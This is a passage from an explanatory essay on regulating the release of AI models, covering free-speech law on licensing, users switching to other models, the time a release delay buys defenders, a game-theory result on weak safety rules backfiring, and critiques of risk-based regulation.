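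A licence for releasing models could be lawful even if courts treated it as a restriction on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set conditions for boards that reviewed films before cinemas could show them. Within a short, fixed period, the board had to either approve the film or go to court and prove that it was not protected speech, and the court had to rule promptly. Mark and Scher expect an AI licensing system with suitable procedures to survive a challenge. They think a system for classifying AI research as secret would have to meet the much harder standard from the Pentagon Papers case.

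The Fable 5 order had none of the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The government could argue that it was controlling the export of a technology and not speech, but it made a similar argument for its controls on encryption. It eventually relaxed those controls after court rulings and executive decisions, and encryption became essential to online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this as a case where a restriction aimed at criminals could have done a great deal of harm to everybody else.

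A developer's own refusal is legally different from a state order. The free speech guarantee in the US Constitution limits the government, so a company that declines to write something does not violate it. A user who is refused can also try another company, whereas a state order can apply to every company.

This difference shrinks if officials put pressure on the developer. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about "objectionable" titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission, even though the commission had no power to ban books itself. OpenAI's agreement to limit the release of GPT-5.6 after a government request raises a similar question about informal government pressure.

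Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a government could use control over release to influence what models say. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He says this has happened in China, where registration began as a light requirement and regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics.

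Loesel would keep testing voluntary to avoid this, but the voluntary American review has had its own problems with secrecy and possible favouritism. A law that covered only a few named dangers and let developers go to court would give them firmer grounds to refuse a political demand, though a future legislature could still add to the list.

### Users who move elsewhere

If a rule covers only some developers, users may switch to others. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), computer scientist Benjamin Laufer writes that a few weeks after the US government made Anthropic restrict its newest models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that export controls cannot stop the spread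 of frontier AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, a scarce material that governments can track. Developers already know how to build capable AI models, so a government that wanted to keep such abilities scarce would need increasingly severe controls. It might start by restricting the release of weights and end by restricting where researchers can travel. A cheaper training method could still defeat these controls and catch society unprepared.

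Withdrawing a model can increase harm if its users switch to a less protected one. Suppose 100 attackers use a hosted model whose filter stops 95 of them. If the government makes the developer withdraw the model, and ten of the attackers find an equally capable open model without a filter, ten will get help instead of five. Honest users who switch will also lose whatever protection the hosted service gave them.

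As with a dangerous finding, a delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every d months, and attackers need g months to get an equivalent model. The share of systems that defenders can repair in that time is

1 − 2^(−g/d)

The table shows the result for illustrative values.

| Time for defenders to repair half | One-month gap | Four-month gap | One-year gap |
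|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 29% | 75% | 98% |
| 1 year | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| 5 years | 1% | 5% | 13% |

A delay of a few months helps with software that is quick to repair, but it does little for weaknesses that take years to fix. Defenders also need to know what to repair, so most of the delay is wasted unless they get early access to the model or to the flaws it has found. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders this kind of advantage.

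Holding back a hosted model achieves almost nothing if an open model with the same dangerous ability is already available. If the open model is weaker or needs expensive computers, the delay may stop a lone criminal for longer than it stops a foreign intelligence service. A rule covering every developer near the frontier would delay access more effectively than an order against one company, but it would require foreign governments to cooperate.

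Displacement matters less where the harm depends on a particular service. Many people could have made fake images with another tool in January 2026, but Grok posted its images publicly on X, where there was a large audience. Someone who moved to an obscure app would have lost that audience, so a check on Grok could have prevented a lot of harm.

### Rules that make products less safe

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by the advocacy group Encode, argues that barriers to release lengthen the time in which only the developer can examine an advanced model, and do not address the risks of using it internally. Giving outside evaluators access during development, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, addresses part of this objection.

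A rule may also lead one company to leave safety to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), which Laufer says later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, uses a mathematical model to study this. In it, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how safe to make it. A downstream company then adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes, and can make it safer still. The two agree in advance how to share the revenue.

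In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. A regulator can set a minimum for either company, and both always obey. Suppose the developer adds an amount a, the downstream company adds b, and the revenue is equal to the total safety, a + b. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: (a + b)/2 − a²

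downstream company: (a + b)/2 − b²

With no rule, the developer and the downstream company each do best by adding 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the downstream company to bring the finished product up to 0.4, which is below the level it reaches without a rule. The developer can add nothing, knowing that the downstream company must reach 0.4 alone. The developer saves more in costs than it loses in revenue, and the product becomes less safe. The table gives the results for this rule and two stricter ones.

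| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream company adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must add 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in every version of the simple model where the companies share the revenue, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety. A rule is weak if the level it requires is below the one the companies would have reached without it. A stricter rule on the downstream company avoids the fall in safety, but in this example it leaves that company with no profit while the developer does very little.

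Rules that bind both the developer and the downstream company can make the product safer and both companies richer. The companies would like to promise each other to invest more, but once the developer has invested, the downstream company does better by cutting its own share. A legal minimum makes the promise credible, which could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The result is therefore a reason to be careful about where to place a rule, but it gives little support to having no rules. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both model developers and the companies that build on their models, though the theory cannot show whether those duties are set at the right level. Laufer says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model also treats safety as a single number that a regulator can observe, which is far from true of AI.

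It also assumes that safety earns money. Customers may pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for a tool that is harder to use against strangers. A weak rule on the downstream company backfires when it leads the developer to cut safety investment it was making voluntarily. If the developer invests nothing in preventing a certain kind of misuse, the rule cannot make it invest less.

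### Harms that are hard to measure

Some critics think preventive rules are too friendly to technology. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argues that laws based on assessing and reducing risk are usually written on the assumption that people will adopt a system despite its harms. Such laws are designed to fix the system, and seldom require anybody to consider whether it should be used. They work best for harms that are easy to count, and tend to miss other harms and the marginalised people who often bear them.

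A weakness of the rule for releasing a single output is that somebody has to put a number on the loss from a hazardous output. An engineer can estimate the cost of a broken booking system from cancelled appointments, but it is much harder to put a number on a woman's humiliation when a fake sexual image of her circulates at work. If the company chooses a low number, the calculation will favour release. The choice will look technical, but it is a judgement about how much her humiliation matters, which is another of Kaminski's objections.

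A company can also reduce a hazard in its model without reducing the harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of people who suffer mental health problems after long conversations with a chatbot. A filter that looks for forbidden content may miss these cases, and long conversations can weaken the model's safety training. The essay recommends starting from the harm and tracing everything that contributes to it, including how people use the system. It also recommends involving outside experts who understand the problem.

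Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by banning a use outright, as the EU has done with nudification systems. They do not have to estimate the harm from each image to decide that nobody should sell a tool for making such images. For uses they allow, they could require companies to consult the people likely to be harmed and give those people a way to challenge the assessment.

Kaminski also points out that risk regulation typically does not compensate injured people, and that the version used for AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. A company could complete every required assessment and owe nothing to someone its product later hurt, unless that person had a separate right to sue.
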